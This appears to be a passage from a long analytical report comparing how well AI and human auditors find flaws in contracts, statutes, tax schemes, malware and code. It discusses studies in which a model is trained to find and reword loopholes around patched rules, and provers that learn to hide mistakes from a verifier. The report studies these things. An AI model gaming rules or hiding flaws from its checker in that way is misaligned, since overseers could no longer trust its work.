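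Even so, the models did badly when asked only whether a contract contained a discrepancy. In the test where the altered contracts contradicted the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 92.4%, a precision of 48.7% and an accuracy (the share of all its answers that were right) of 48.1%. These scores imply that it flagged about 95% of the untouched contracts.

Suppose there were 1,000 contracts, of which *a* were altered. The model correctly flagged 0.924*a* of them. Since those made up 48.7% of its alarms, it raised about 1.897*a* alarms in total, of which 0.973*a* were false. Its right answers were the altered contracts it flagged plus the untouched ones it passed:

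0.924*a* + (1,000 − *a* − 0.973*a*) = 1,000 − 1.049*a*.

An accuracy of 48.1% means that this equals 481, so *a* is about 495.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered contracts | 457 | 38 | 495 |
| Untouched contracts | 481 | 24 | 505 |
| Total | 938 | 62 | 1,000 |

The model flagged untouched contracts slightly more often than altered ones, so its flags were no use for finding the altered ones. A program that flagged every contract would have had perfect recall and slightly better precision and accuracy than the model.

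Yet Roy Choudhury and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Flash first among the four models they tested on this kind of contract. They ranked the models by *F1*, a common measure that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 63.8%, but a program that flags every document as flawed would have scored about 66%. When half the documents contain flaws, an auditor can get a fairly high F1 score by flagging nearly all of them. A hospital choosing a contract auditor should therefore also ask for its false-alarm rate on contracts that the hospital's lawyers consider sound.

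The other models also did poorly on the same alteration. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 77% of the altered contracts and, by the same calculation, about 73% of the untouched ones, so its flags were only slight evidence of an alteration. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did worse than guessing, flagging 51% of the altered contracts and about 83% of the untouched ones. Weak legal reading alone wouldn't explain that result, so something about the test itself may have skewed its answers, and the exact figures may be unreliable.

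Some of the alarms on untouched contracts may also have been right. The originals were real commercial agreements, which can contain mistakes, such as the missing waiver in the casino contract. Roy Choudhury and colleagues counted every alarm on an original as false because they knew which flaws they had added but not which ones were already there.

In a harder task than answering yes or no, the models had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it. AI judges typically gave their explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only around 2 for completeness. When the flaw conflicted with a law, even the best model identified the right law less than 14% of the time. Giving the models one worked example made them miss fewer flaws but also report more that weren't there.

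CLAUSE tests each alteration separately. Roy Choudhury and colleagues note that real contracts can contain problems that interact, such as an ambiguous definition that causes an inconsistency elsewhere. The benchmark therefore does not show how well the models would detect a flaw like the one in the hospital's contract.

### Telling the auditor what to look for

Models judge contract clauses better when someone has already distilled the relevant law for them. In *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas and Matthes (2025) asked models to label clauses as valid, unfair or void. They tested models with no legal background, with the full text of the relevant laws and court rulings, and with short guidelines drawn from those sources. The full texts helped moderately, but the guidelines helped much more, especially in finding void clauses, and raised the best overall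 score to 80%.

That score is a weighted F1. Wardas and Matthes calculated F1 for each of the three labels and averaged the results, giving common labels more weight. Such an average can hide failures on rare labels. If 90% of the clauses in a set were valid, a model that called every clause valid would score about 85% without finding any bad ones. The improved recall on void clauses is therefore better evidence that the guidelines worked than the 80% score is.

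Wardas and Matthes also compared the models with lawyers and found that models given the full legal sources performed substantially worse. The gap seems to lie partly in working out, from statutes and judgments, the few questions that decide whether a clause is lawful. Once somebody has done that, a model can apply the answers to any number of contracts. Lawyers for a hospital that signs many similar contracts could therefore write a guideline once, for instance that no definition may let a supplier decide when its own duties apply. But guidelines drawn from past rulings cover only problems that courts have already seen, so a drafter can look for a new one.

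The models of 2025 made many mistakes even when asked a precise question. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real contracts, asking them to find clauses of 41 named kinds, such as the one that sets the renewal term. Nobody had hidden the clauses, and in about 70% of cases the right answer was that the contract had no such clause. The best F1 was 0.64. GPT-4.1's published scores imply a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same recall but a precision of only about 38%, because it often produced a clause when there was none.

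The scoring was strict, since a model got no credit for quoting only part of the relevant passage. A partial quote is less of a problem for a hospital, whose lawyer can read the rest of the paragraph. But the hospital's question is much harder than any of the 41, because the hospital wants to know whether anything in ninety pages undermines what it thinks it is buying, and it can't name the kind of clause in advance.

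These results give little support to the idea that AI auditors of legal documents improve quickly as models become more capable. In Liu and colleagues' test, the small version of GPT-4.1 did as well as the full one. Larger open models generally beat smaller ones, but by shrinking margins as size increased. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered its F1 in four of five comparisons, perhaps because it overcomplicated a simple search. Sadler and Sherburn's results showed no clear trend either, with Claude Opus 4 scoring below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. But all these comparisons cover models from a narrow period, and most of the long-reasoning tests used small models, so they can't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do on the same contracts. No one appears to have published that comparison.

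### New flaws in German law

In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts reported in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that AI models had found "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law. They believe that nobody had recorded any of them before. If they are right, these were real mistakes that the government's own lawyers had missed, rather than flaws planted with a known answer.

Ringe and Folkerts published only some of the vulnerabilities, holding back those they thought could cause serious harm if exploited. In their case study, they give three examples, all concerning the same formal requirement for government regulations. They claim that certain provisions don't meet this requirement and are therefore void, though for the first example they write only that the rule "may be void".

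That caution is sensible, because a court would make the final decision. Ringe and Folkerts themselves think courts neutralise most legal vulnerabilities through interpretation, much as the Tenth Circuit looked past the wording of the tax code in the Liberty Global case. No court appears to have ruled on any of the published examples, and no outside lawyer appears to have published a check of them. Schneier, who has long argued that AI will find loopholes faster than governments can close them, shared the findings with readers but did not test them.

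The published examples should be fairly easy to check, except where a court might disagree. Ringe and Folkerts set out the texts side by side, so a German lawyer can compare them without repeating the search. This fits Leike's principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. But outsiders can't evaluate the withheld findings. A list of successes also doesn't show the models' precision, which depends on how many of their other suggestions were wrong.

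Machines could plausibly be good at this sort of search. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) starts from a Yale class on tools that use mathematical logic to check software. Microsoft used one such tool to catch bugs in device drivers, the programs that let Windows communicate with printers and other hardware, before they reached customers. Shapiro argues that machines that apply rules more literally than the people who wrote them can find loopholes before lawyers do. This literal reading suits formal requirements, which a regulation either meets or doesn't, better than it suits questions such as whether a contract price is fair.

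### Any flaw or a given flaw

The German findings are compatible with the low scores on broken statutes because the two tasks are very different. Ringe and Folkerts could look anywhere in German law and count any genuine flaw as a success, while Sadler and Sherburn's test counted only one flaw in each act. Even a poor auditor can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Newer models may also account for part of the difference in results.

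Suppose a country has 1,000 regulations, of which 50 contain a serious flaw, and an auditor notices each flaw with a probability of 4%. That is roughly the share of right answers across all six models in the statute test. If the auditor reads everything, and its chances on each flaw are independent, the probability that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Suppose the law contains 50 undiscovered flaws and an AI auditor finds two of them on average. Its owners could truthfully announce that AI had discovered new flaws in the law, even though it had missed the other 48. If a minister asked it to check one particular flawed regulation, it would have only a one in 25 chance of finding the problem.

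People who search for any flaw can also choose what kind to look for. They can pick a requirement that is easy to state, ask the same question about thousands of regulations and follow up the most promising answers. An auditor looking for a planted flaw can't choose this way, because the drafter has already decided the kind of flaw and where to put it. The drafter will also avoid the kinds that auditors check routinely.

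Repeated attempts help with some flaws much more than with others. According to Diakopoulos, the models found the flaw in five of the nine statute puzzles between 3% and 30% of the time. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts will find the flaw at least once about 97% of the time, and a lawyer who can recognise a good answer needs only one. But no model solved any of the other four puzzles, although the six models together made 120 attempts at each. Someone looking for any flaw can ignore such cases, but a drafter who could test drafts against the auditor would choose flaws like these.

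Which ability matters depends on the user's goal. A company that wants to escape a regulation needs only one flaw that works, even if the search misses many others. For that purpose, the German findings are more useful than a score of 10%. They also give some support to Schneier's view that old laws are vulnerable.

A hospital about to sign a contract has the opposite problem. Finding a misnumbered clause on page 12 doesn't protect it from the definition on page 71, and might even reassure its manager that the auditor was thorough. The tests with planted flaws are the better guide for the hospital, although they are old. Their results so far favour the drafter, but the drafters were lawyers and a language model whose aim was to build an exam, rather than opponents with money at stake.

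A legislature is somewhere in between. It would like to find every flaw, but it also benefits from each one it fixes, whether or not someone planted it. Accepting only one answer therefore understates how useful an auditor might be to a legislature. A fairer test of that usefulness would have lawyers judge every problem the models reported, and would include unaltered acts to measure how often the models raised false alarms. This would take lawyers far more time than marking answers against a key.

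Diakopoulos urges governments to run AI models over existing law and new drafts, and Ringe and Folkerts suggest that lawmakers may need advanced AI to make legislation more robust. The published German examples are a good place to start, because a ministry could check each new regulation against the same formal requirement before issuing it. This check would not catch an act whose definitions narrow its duties, since such an act can still meet every formal requirement.

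## Tax schemes and closed loopholes: which side adapts faster

American tax officials disallowed a widely sold tax shelter called BOSS ("Bond and Options Sales Strategies") and changed their audits to catch it. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) report in *Detecting tax evasion* that the new audits failed to detect the next variant, "Son of BOSS".

Promoters sold the Son of BOSS tax shelter to companies and rich individuals in the late 1990s and 2000. The IRS declared it abusive in August 2000 and ordered promoters to keep lists of their investors, but didn't offer those investors a settlement until nearly four years later (IRS, 2004). By then the IRS knew of transactions that had understated tax by an estimated $6 billion or more. Investors who settled had to give up all the losses they had claimed, and those who hadn't already disclosed the scheme also paid a penalty of 10% or 20%. In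 2005 the IRS announced that it had collected $3.2 billion, including interest and penalties, from 1,165 investors who settled.

The scheme's designers adapted faster, but many of its users still lost because the IRS could examine their old returns. When the IRS settles with investors, though, promoters keep the fees those investors paid them, so designing the next variant may be profitable even when the last one failed its users.

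### Schemes and audits that evolve together

Hemberg and colleagues built a simulation of this contest, with no language model and no real tax returns. It contains 100 sequences of transactions and 100 audit score sheets. Each sheet gives points to a few kinds of suspicious event, and the points must add up to one because auditors have limited time. A sequence's audit score, *s*, is the total of the points for the events in it, and the simulation treats this as the chance of an audit. If the sequence lets a taxpayer deduct a loss of *L*, the scheme scores

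*L*(1 − *s*),

and the score sheet gets the same number with a minus sign.

Suppose a sheet assigns 0.2 points to event A, 0.3 to event B and 0.5 to event C. A scheme that creates a $100,000 deduction and triggers only event B scores 100,000 × 0.7 = 70,000, and the sheet's score is −70,000. If the auditor raises B to 0.8 and cuts A and C to 0.1 each, the scheme's score falls to 20,000. But the same change raises the score of an equally large scheme that triggers only event A from 80,000 to 90,000.

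In each round, the program tests every scheme against half the score sheets and every sheet against half the schemes. It then combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation, favouring the best of each. Hemberg and colleagues ran three experiments with a known partnership scheme called iBOB, changing only what the auditors could see.

In the first experiment, the score sheets had no item for iBOB. The program found the scheme in 34% of its runs, and each time the scheme took over the population. The score sheets then stopped changing, since moving points among the other items made no difference. Hemberg and colleagues expect the program would have found iBOB in most of the remaining runs too if they had gone on longer.

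The second experiment added the missing item, so that every profitable scheme would trigger at least one. Evasion stayed at its minimum throughout. This is slightly odd, because the four items kept their starting average of 0.25 points each, and by the formula a scheme that triggered one item once would keep 75% of its value. The suppression may therefore depend on schemes triggering several items, or the same one repeatedly.

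In the third experiment, every score sheet had to give one of its items no points. Schemes shifted to exploit the unscored item, and auditors moved points to cover it, which left another item unscored for the next scheme to exploit. This cycle continued for as long as the simulation ran.

Hemberg and colleagues added this constraint to produce sustained cycles, so the cycling is not evidence that real tax contests must behave the same way. It shows what happens if auditors can never check everything, which is a reasonable assumption for a tax authority. Auditors could check everything in the second experiment only because the simulated world contained four suspicious things.

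A new scheme spread through its population within a few rounds, while the audits caught up gradually. Even after one score sheet could catch the scheme, that sheet took time to spread, and the scheme survived in the meantime. Hemberg and colleagues think this lag mirrors real audits, but it could also come from how they represented the two sides. A single change can turn a worthless sequence of transactions into a working scheme, whereas a score sheet improves by shifting points a little at a time. Nobody has matched the rounds to months or years. If anything, the simulation makes the auditor adapt too fast, because it learns the result of every contest immediately, while a real authority has to finish an audit first.

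### Finding schemes before taxpayers use them

An authority could avoid some of this delay by searching the law for schemes itself. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into formal rules. A program then generated many ways for one multinational to set up the same business in the same countries. These arrangements were economically equivalent, so they should have earned about the same profit after tax.

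When Fratrič and colleagues sorted the tax plans by profit, the results fell in steep steps, each suggesting a different tax structure. They then looked for laws that appeared unusually often among the most profitable plans, which led them to provisions behind a notorious scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020. A government could run this kind of test on a law before anyone files a return under it. But the researchers picked a famous scheme as their example and included the laws it needed. An unknown scheme might rely on a law that nobody thought to translate.

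Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that translating law into code will scale, because even a few sections take so much work, so they gave language models the legal text instead. Their dataset contains 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. For each strategy, an expert wrote a broken version, replacing one step so that it would certainly fail. The models had to say whether each version was viable, meaning it had at least a reasonable basis in law.

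| Model | Known strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

An expert would have accepted none of the broken versions. The models performed this poorly even though the researchers had already reworded the broken steps to rule out facts that the models kept assuming in order to rescue a strategy. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call the tendency "agreement bias". It is a serious weakness in an auditor that has to sort through many possible schemes, most of which don't work.

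Another of their experiments gives an idea of how many that might be. They asked two models from 2024 to invent strategies from scratch, and an expert judged 18 of the 72 results to be workable. Suppose a tax agency has 100 such strategies, 25 of which work, and a model judges them as accurately as it judged the ones in the table. The agency would get these results:

| Model | Working strategies accepted | Broken strategies accepted | Precision |
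|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24 | 25 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 29 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 42 | 37% |

When models graded some of the invented tax strategies, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. The rank correlation was 0.30 to 0.48 for the three models, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. An expert would therefore still have to check each promising strategy. Building and verifying one entry in the dataset took at least nine hours, and many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Wealthy taxpayers can probably buy more expert time than a tax agency can.

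The 18 include the apparently new scheme that the researchers hope will encourage governments to use AI. OpenAI's o1-preview produced it, and a search of court decisions, IRS documents and other sources found no precedent. This shows that a model could help invent schemes in 2024, even though models were still poor at judging them in 2025. That gap may have closed since. All these models are old by late 2026, and their successors are much better at mathematics and programming, which also depend on careful reasoning from fixed rules, so the scores are a weak guide to what a tax agency could do with a current model.

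### A hundred rounds of patching

More recently, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to do well under a set of rules without ever asking it to look for loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the patches that regulators had added to close loopholes. The other 40 systems had planted loopholes, and half of those systems were set in invented worlds.

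Qwen3-30B-A3B, a medium-sized model with downloadable weights, read the rules and a list of what earned or lost points, then wrote plans for getting a high score. A second model worked out each plan's actions and their consequences. Plans that broke a patch or made no sense earned nothing. Any other plan earned between 0 and 1 for its rank within its batch, with the top plan earning 1. It also earned 1 if it beat the best score so far, or 0.5 if it didn't. Training made plans with above-average rewards more likely.

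After each round, the system wrote a patch for every loophole the model had successfully used and added it to the rules for the next round. Over ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had historically closed. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a real patch. An AI judge decided what counted as a match and agreed with people on 93 of 100 examples.

The model had much of this ability before training. The untrained model found 54% of the historical loopholes when it could write the same number of plans in one go. It may have memorized some of them, because they had appeared in news reports and policy documents. But memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the untrained model also found 61% of the planted loopholes in the invented worlds, compared with 52% for the trained model. Training helped most when the rules kept changing. An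 untrained model that saw the new patches each round found 43% of the historical loopholes, compared with 61% for the trained model.

The model was much worse at recognising its own loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review them, it flagged 37% on average. It did better when a strategy involved an obvious legal or ethical problem, and tended to miss ambiguous procedures and gaps between institutions. The 37% figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how often the model would flag an honest plan.

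The researchers continued to 100 rounds for five of the real rule systems. The model kept finding loopholes, but most of its best scores came early.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with best score | Plans that passed in final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
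| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the loopholes didn't run out. Many patches banned the visible features of a plan but not what made it work, so the model kept the same trick and reworded it to fit the new rule. Lenders made a similar mistake when they blocked J.Crew's manoeuvre but left the wider loophole open.

The table is less discouraging for patch writers than the number of loopholes suggests. Later loopholes were usually worth less than the best early ones, and by the last round no plan passed in four of the five systems. The patches may have blocked the model's remaining strategies, or the model may have started writing unusable plans. Either way, a regulator would care more about the cost of the remaining loopholes than their number.

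Only the loophole-seeker learned in this experiment. The model that ran the simulation stayed fixed, and the patch-writer wasn't trained to write lasting patches. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, trained both their prover and their verifier. This study shows that a model trained for the contest can keep getting around patches from one that isn't. If the patch-writer had been trained too, it might have learned to block the underlying trick, but these results don't show how the contest would then have gone.

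Multiplying the point penalty for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first loophole but barely reduced how many the model eventually found. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the count includes loopholes that a cautious person might not risk using.

The drug-patent system gives the clearest comparison with real institutions. The simulation's first patch matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003. The next ones limited a practice that the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress still hadn't passed in 2026. Liu and colleagues call this ordering only a tendency, and the model's training data may have covered all of these reforms. Still, the simulation could add a rule after every round, which no legislature can do. This supports Schneier's argument that fixing loopholes is the slow part.

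### AI in partnership audits

The IRS already uses AI to decide which large partnerships to audit. A partnership pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to its partners, some of which may be partnerships too, so tracing them can mean working through many layers. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, the number of returns from partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from about 141,000 to 335,000, while the share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. These figures come from *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS.

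The IRS ran its model on returns for 2021 and then had specialists review a selection. The 82 partnerships it chose averaged more than $10 billion in assets.

| Stage | Partnership returns |
|---|---|
| Screened by the model | 282,884 |
| Identified as among the largest | 1,617 |
| Selected for specialist review | 150 |
| Chosen for audit, including related partnerships | 82 |
| Closed by the end of 2025 | 36 |
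| Closed with no change to the return | 33 |

92% of the closed cases ended with no change. The other three ended either with an adjustment or without an audit, and TIGTA withheld the number of each.

This early no-change rate looks terrible, but it is probably biased. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. The final rate would be 40% if every remaining case led to a change and 96% if none did.

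It isn't clear that the model made anything worse, either. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Tax Enforcement* (2023) that more than 80% of large-partnership audits for tax years 2010 to 2018 had changed nothing. GAO defined large partnerships differently, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its models did better than earlier methods. It had tested the partnership model before using it, but had not run a pilot.

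A no-change result is also ambiguous as evidence of a false alarm. GAO notes that the partnership may have been honest, or the auditors may have failed to find the problem among its layers. To look for cases the model had missed, the IRS had specialists review a random sample of 51 returns that the model had rated as no risk. The check was sensible, but the sample was so small that even if all 51 were clean, as many as 6% of such returns could still have had a problem.

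The no-change rate also doesn't measure how much money an audit brings in. The IRS tested another model, for choosing individuals' returns, that would have raised more tax per hour of work but also produced more audits with no change. For complex partnerships, TIGTA cites a study in which each dollar spent on audits brought in $20. But GAO found that in its earlier period, audits that changed a large partnership's return had an average adjustment of minus $264,000. It is hard to know which pattern the 82 cases will follow until more of them finish.

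The partnership model mainly flags outliers, such as unusually high expenses compared with other partnerships, and uses specialists' judgments about which kinds of transaction are risky. The IRS chose this approach partly because large partnerships keep changing their behaviour. A model that flags anything unusual doesn't need past examples of a scheme, so it might have flagged Son of BOSS when the scheme was new. But an unusual return can be honest, and a scheme can look ordinary, either by design or because so many partnerships use it.

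Audit results could help the model learn the difference, but they arrive slowly, whereas auditors in Hemberg's simulation got them every round. The IRS approved the model in April 2023 and late that year chose its cases from 2021 returns. More than half of those cases were still open at the end of 2025. GAO recommended in 2023 that the IRS create a formal process for feeding results back into its models. In February 2026, officials were still assembling the data and hoped to update the models by the end of September.

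Better detection doesn't help much if nobody follows it up. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182. Those 345 cases were strong candidates for an audit, but the IRS audited none of them as a result. Two rounds of review had used up much of the three years it generally has to examine a return, and it wanted its staff for other work, including cases chosen with AI.

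The screening left out 2,204 returns because the IRS ran the model only once, before those returns arrived. The IRS ran it once to leave enough time and staff for the audits, and has since agreed to run it several times a year.

These shortages may get worse. The unit that audits partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten reported in 2022, but also found that the agency's research unit had lost 63 people who worked on AI. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because it may no longer have the staff to audit them. Officials also said that fewer audits would mean less data for retraining models when a new tax law changes how people behave. Malware detectors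 similarly go out of date when attackers change their programs.

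## Malware and code review: which side better tools have helped

Writers of malicious software, or *malware*, have been trying to get past automated detectors for decades. Their contest with the makers of those detectors is the longest-running case of drafters and auditors adapting to each other, and both sides have money at stake.

Detectors work in three main ways. A signature detector compares a file with patterns from known malware, so it rarely raises a false alarm but misses most new malware. A behavioural detector monitors what a program does when it runs, and reacts to suspicious actions such as encrypting all of a user's documents. A learned detector trains on many files that experts have labelled malicious or harmless, and can flag a new file if it resembles known malware.

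### Detectors that go out of date

Researchers reported nearly perfect F1 scores, up to 0.99, for machine-learning detectors of Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two common testing mistakes had inflated such results, and re-examined three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

One mistake is to shuffle apps from different years together. A detector may then train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014, so it learns from later examples that it would not have in real use. The other mistake is to test on an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If half the apps in the test are malicious, its F1 score is about 0.96. If only 5% are malicious, its score falls to about 0.82, because false alarms make up a much larger share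 of its alarms.

Pendlebury and colleagues required every training sample to be older than the test samples, which shows how a detector's performance decays as malware changes (*concept drift*). Retraining helps, but the extended version of their paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Much of the drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often test early versions against public detection tools and keep revising until none of them detects the malware.

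The usual remedy is to have experts label some new files and retrain the detector on them. But the correct labels typically arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out, so the people running a detector can't simply watch its error rate. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the files themselves instead of waiting for labels. Other recent work, reviewed in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), tries to reduce the effort of retraining, for instance by adapting a detector from only a few new samples.

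Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware of the types it was trained on and 40% of malware of other types. Each month, new types replace another 10% of the malware in circulation. If labelling and retraining take three months, 30% of the malware is unfamiliar to the old detector by the time the new one is ready, and the old detector's recall has fallen from 95% to 78.5%.

| Change | Recall just before retraining |
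|---|---|
| None | 78.5% |
| Catch 99% of familiar types instead of 95% | 81.3% |
| Catch 70% of unfamiliar types instead of 40% | 87.5% |
| Retrain after one month instead of three | 89.5% |

Malware detectors lose accuracy as malware changes, a problem known as drift, which suggests that concealment has the advantage when the auditor stays the same. Drift is much weaker evidence about what happens when both sides improve, because detectors can recover after retraining and malware writers also have to keep working to stay ahead. In the example, a more capable auditor helps most if it can recognise malware unlike anything in its training data.

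### Malware that other tools couldn't classify

In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI agent meant to decide whether a program is malicious without any clue to where the program came from. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how the agent takes a program apart with specialist tools and records the evidence for each conclusion so that a person can check it.

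Microsoft reported two tests. The first used Windows drivers, and the malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers are known to use. The second used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for human experts. All of these files were newer than the training data of the agent's language models.

| | Known drivers | Hard files |
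|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 4% |

The second set of figures implies that about 55% of the hard files were malicious. With 4,000 files, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 572 | 1,628 | 2,200 |
| Harmless files | 72 | 1,728 | 1,800 |
| Total | 644 | 3,356 | 4,000 |

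An alarm from Project Ire was therefore strong evidence, since it raised the chance that a file was malicious from 55% to 89%. But if Project Ire raised no alarm, the chance fell only to 49%. Experts could use the alarms to decide which files to examine first, but they would still have to examine the rest.

Judging by the driver test's figures, both tests had about the same share of malware, so a different mixture of files doesn't explain the drop in recall. Some of the known drivers may have been described in the language models' training data, which would have made that test easier. The hard files were also the ones left over after Microsoft's other tools had dealt with the easier ones. Project Ire's 26% recall on them is therefore a good measure of what it added to those tools, but a poor estimate of how it would do on malware in general. If Microsoft's existing tools caught 95% of all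 malware and Project Ire caught 26% of the remainder, total recall would rise to 96.3%.

These results favour detection when malware resembles known cases, and concealment when it had already got past everything else. They come from a prototype built on 2025 models, so a current agent might do much better on the hard files.

Microsoft also points out that malware classification has no "computable validator", meaning no automatic test can confirm a verdict. A program that resists analysis might be malicious, or a company might be protecting its own code. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, the agent contradicted a human expert in several cases and was right.

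### People and AI models reading code

Code review is closer to the hospital's problem, because the reviewer can read the text and is looking for one bad passage in a mostly good document. People aren't especially good at it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, had developers look for known security flaws in a web application. A later paper, reposted on HackerNoon, concludes from this line of research that developers can recognise certain kinds of flaw but that code review catches relatively few security problems. Part of the difficulty is attention, since reviewers who overlook a well-known kind of flaw can often find it once they are warned that it is there.

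*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's 2024 comparison of people with AI models, had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors had an AI critic to practise against, and OpenAI asked them to make sure it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This was a mild requirement, since a bug that the critic caught half the time would meet it seven times in eight, and OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the researchers. Here the tool helped the side hiding the bugs, which fits the earlier finding that Kirchner's sneaky provers learned to hide their mistakes by practising against a verifier.

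OpenAI then trained a model called CriticGPT to point out the bugs, rewarding it for critiques like those the contractors rated highly. The human reviewers it competed with reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tests. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because people made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular programming tools. They expected some people could beat both models.

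Larger models missed fewer bugs, and training on planted bugs helped even more. By a rough extrapolation, a model without that training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its original training to match CriticGPT. This is some of the most direct evidence that auditors improve with capability, but it also shows that practice at the task itself can improve them with less computing power.

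The models invented many more problems than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, though still often. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more of the real ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, they often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone and had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. People mainly threw out false alarms, which is a sensible division of work as long as alarms are easy to check.

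CriticGPT also found problems in work that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The first figure, unlike the second, covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so some of the gap may come from its choosing weaker answers. Choosing weaker answers would still help a supervisor decide what to reread.

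The code in these tests was usually short. The study did not cover bugs spread across many lines, and its critic could not search through several files. The hospital's definition on page 71 is the kind of flaw it left out. The study is therefore evidence that better tools favour detection when a flaw sits in one place.

### Flaws that a crash can confirm

DARPA, the American military's research agency, organized a much larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build AI systems that would find and fix flaws in real software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had about $135,000 to spend on computing and language models, and the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours.

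To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. The organisers could confirm the flaw automatically by running the input, a check that malware detection lacks, so a system could try thousands of wrong ideas without wasting anybody's time.

Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and fixed 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and fixed 25%. Each task cost about $152. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they found 83 more vulnerabilities in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

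Not all of this success came from AI. *Fuzzing* is an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer couldn't, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models, because these could work out what kind of input a program expected. Random changes are unlikely to produce a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file.

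Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. If the hospital had last year's contract, it could give its auditor the same help by asking first about every sentence that had changed.

The teams lost many points to engineering failures. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and a bug prevented another from submitting most of its fixes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have placed in the top three. The rise from 37% to 86% is therefore partly a result of easier or different challenges and better preparation, so it is not a good measure of how quickly AI was improving.

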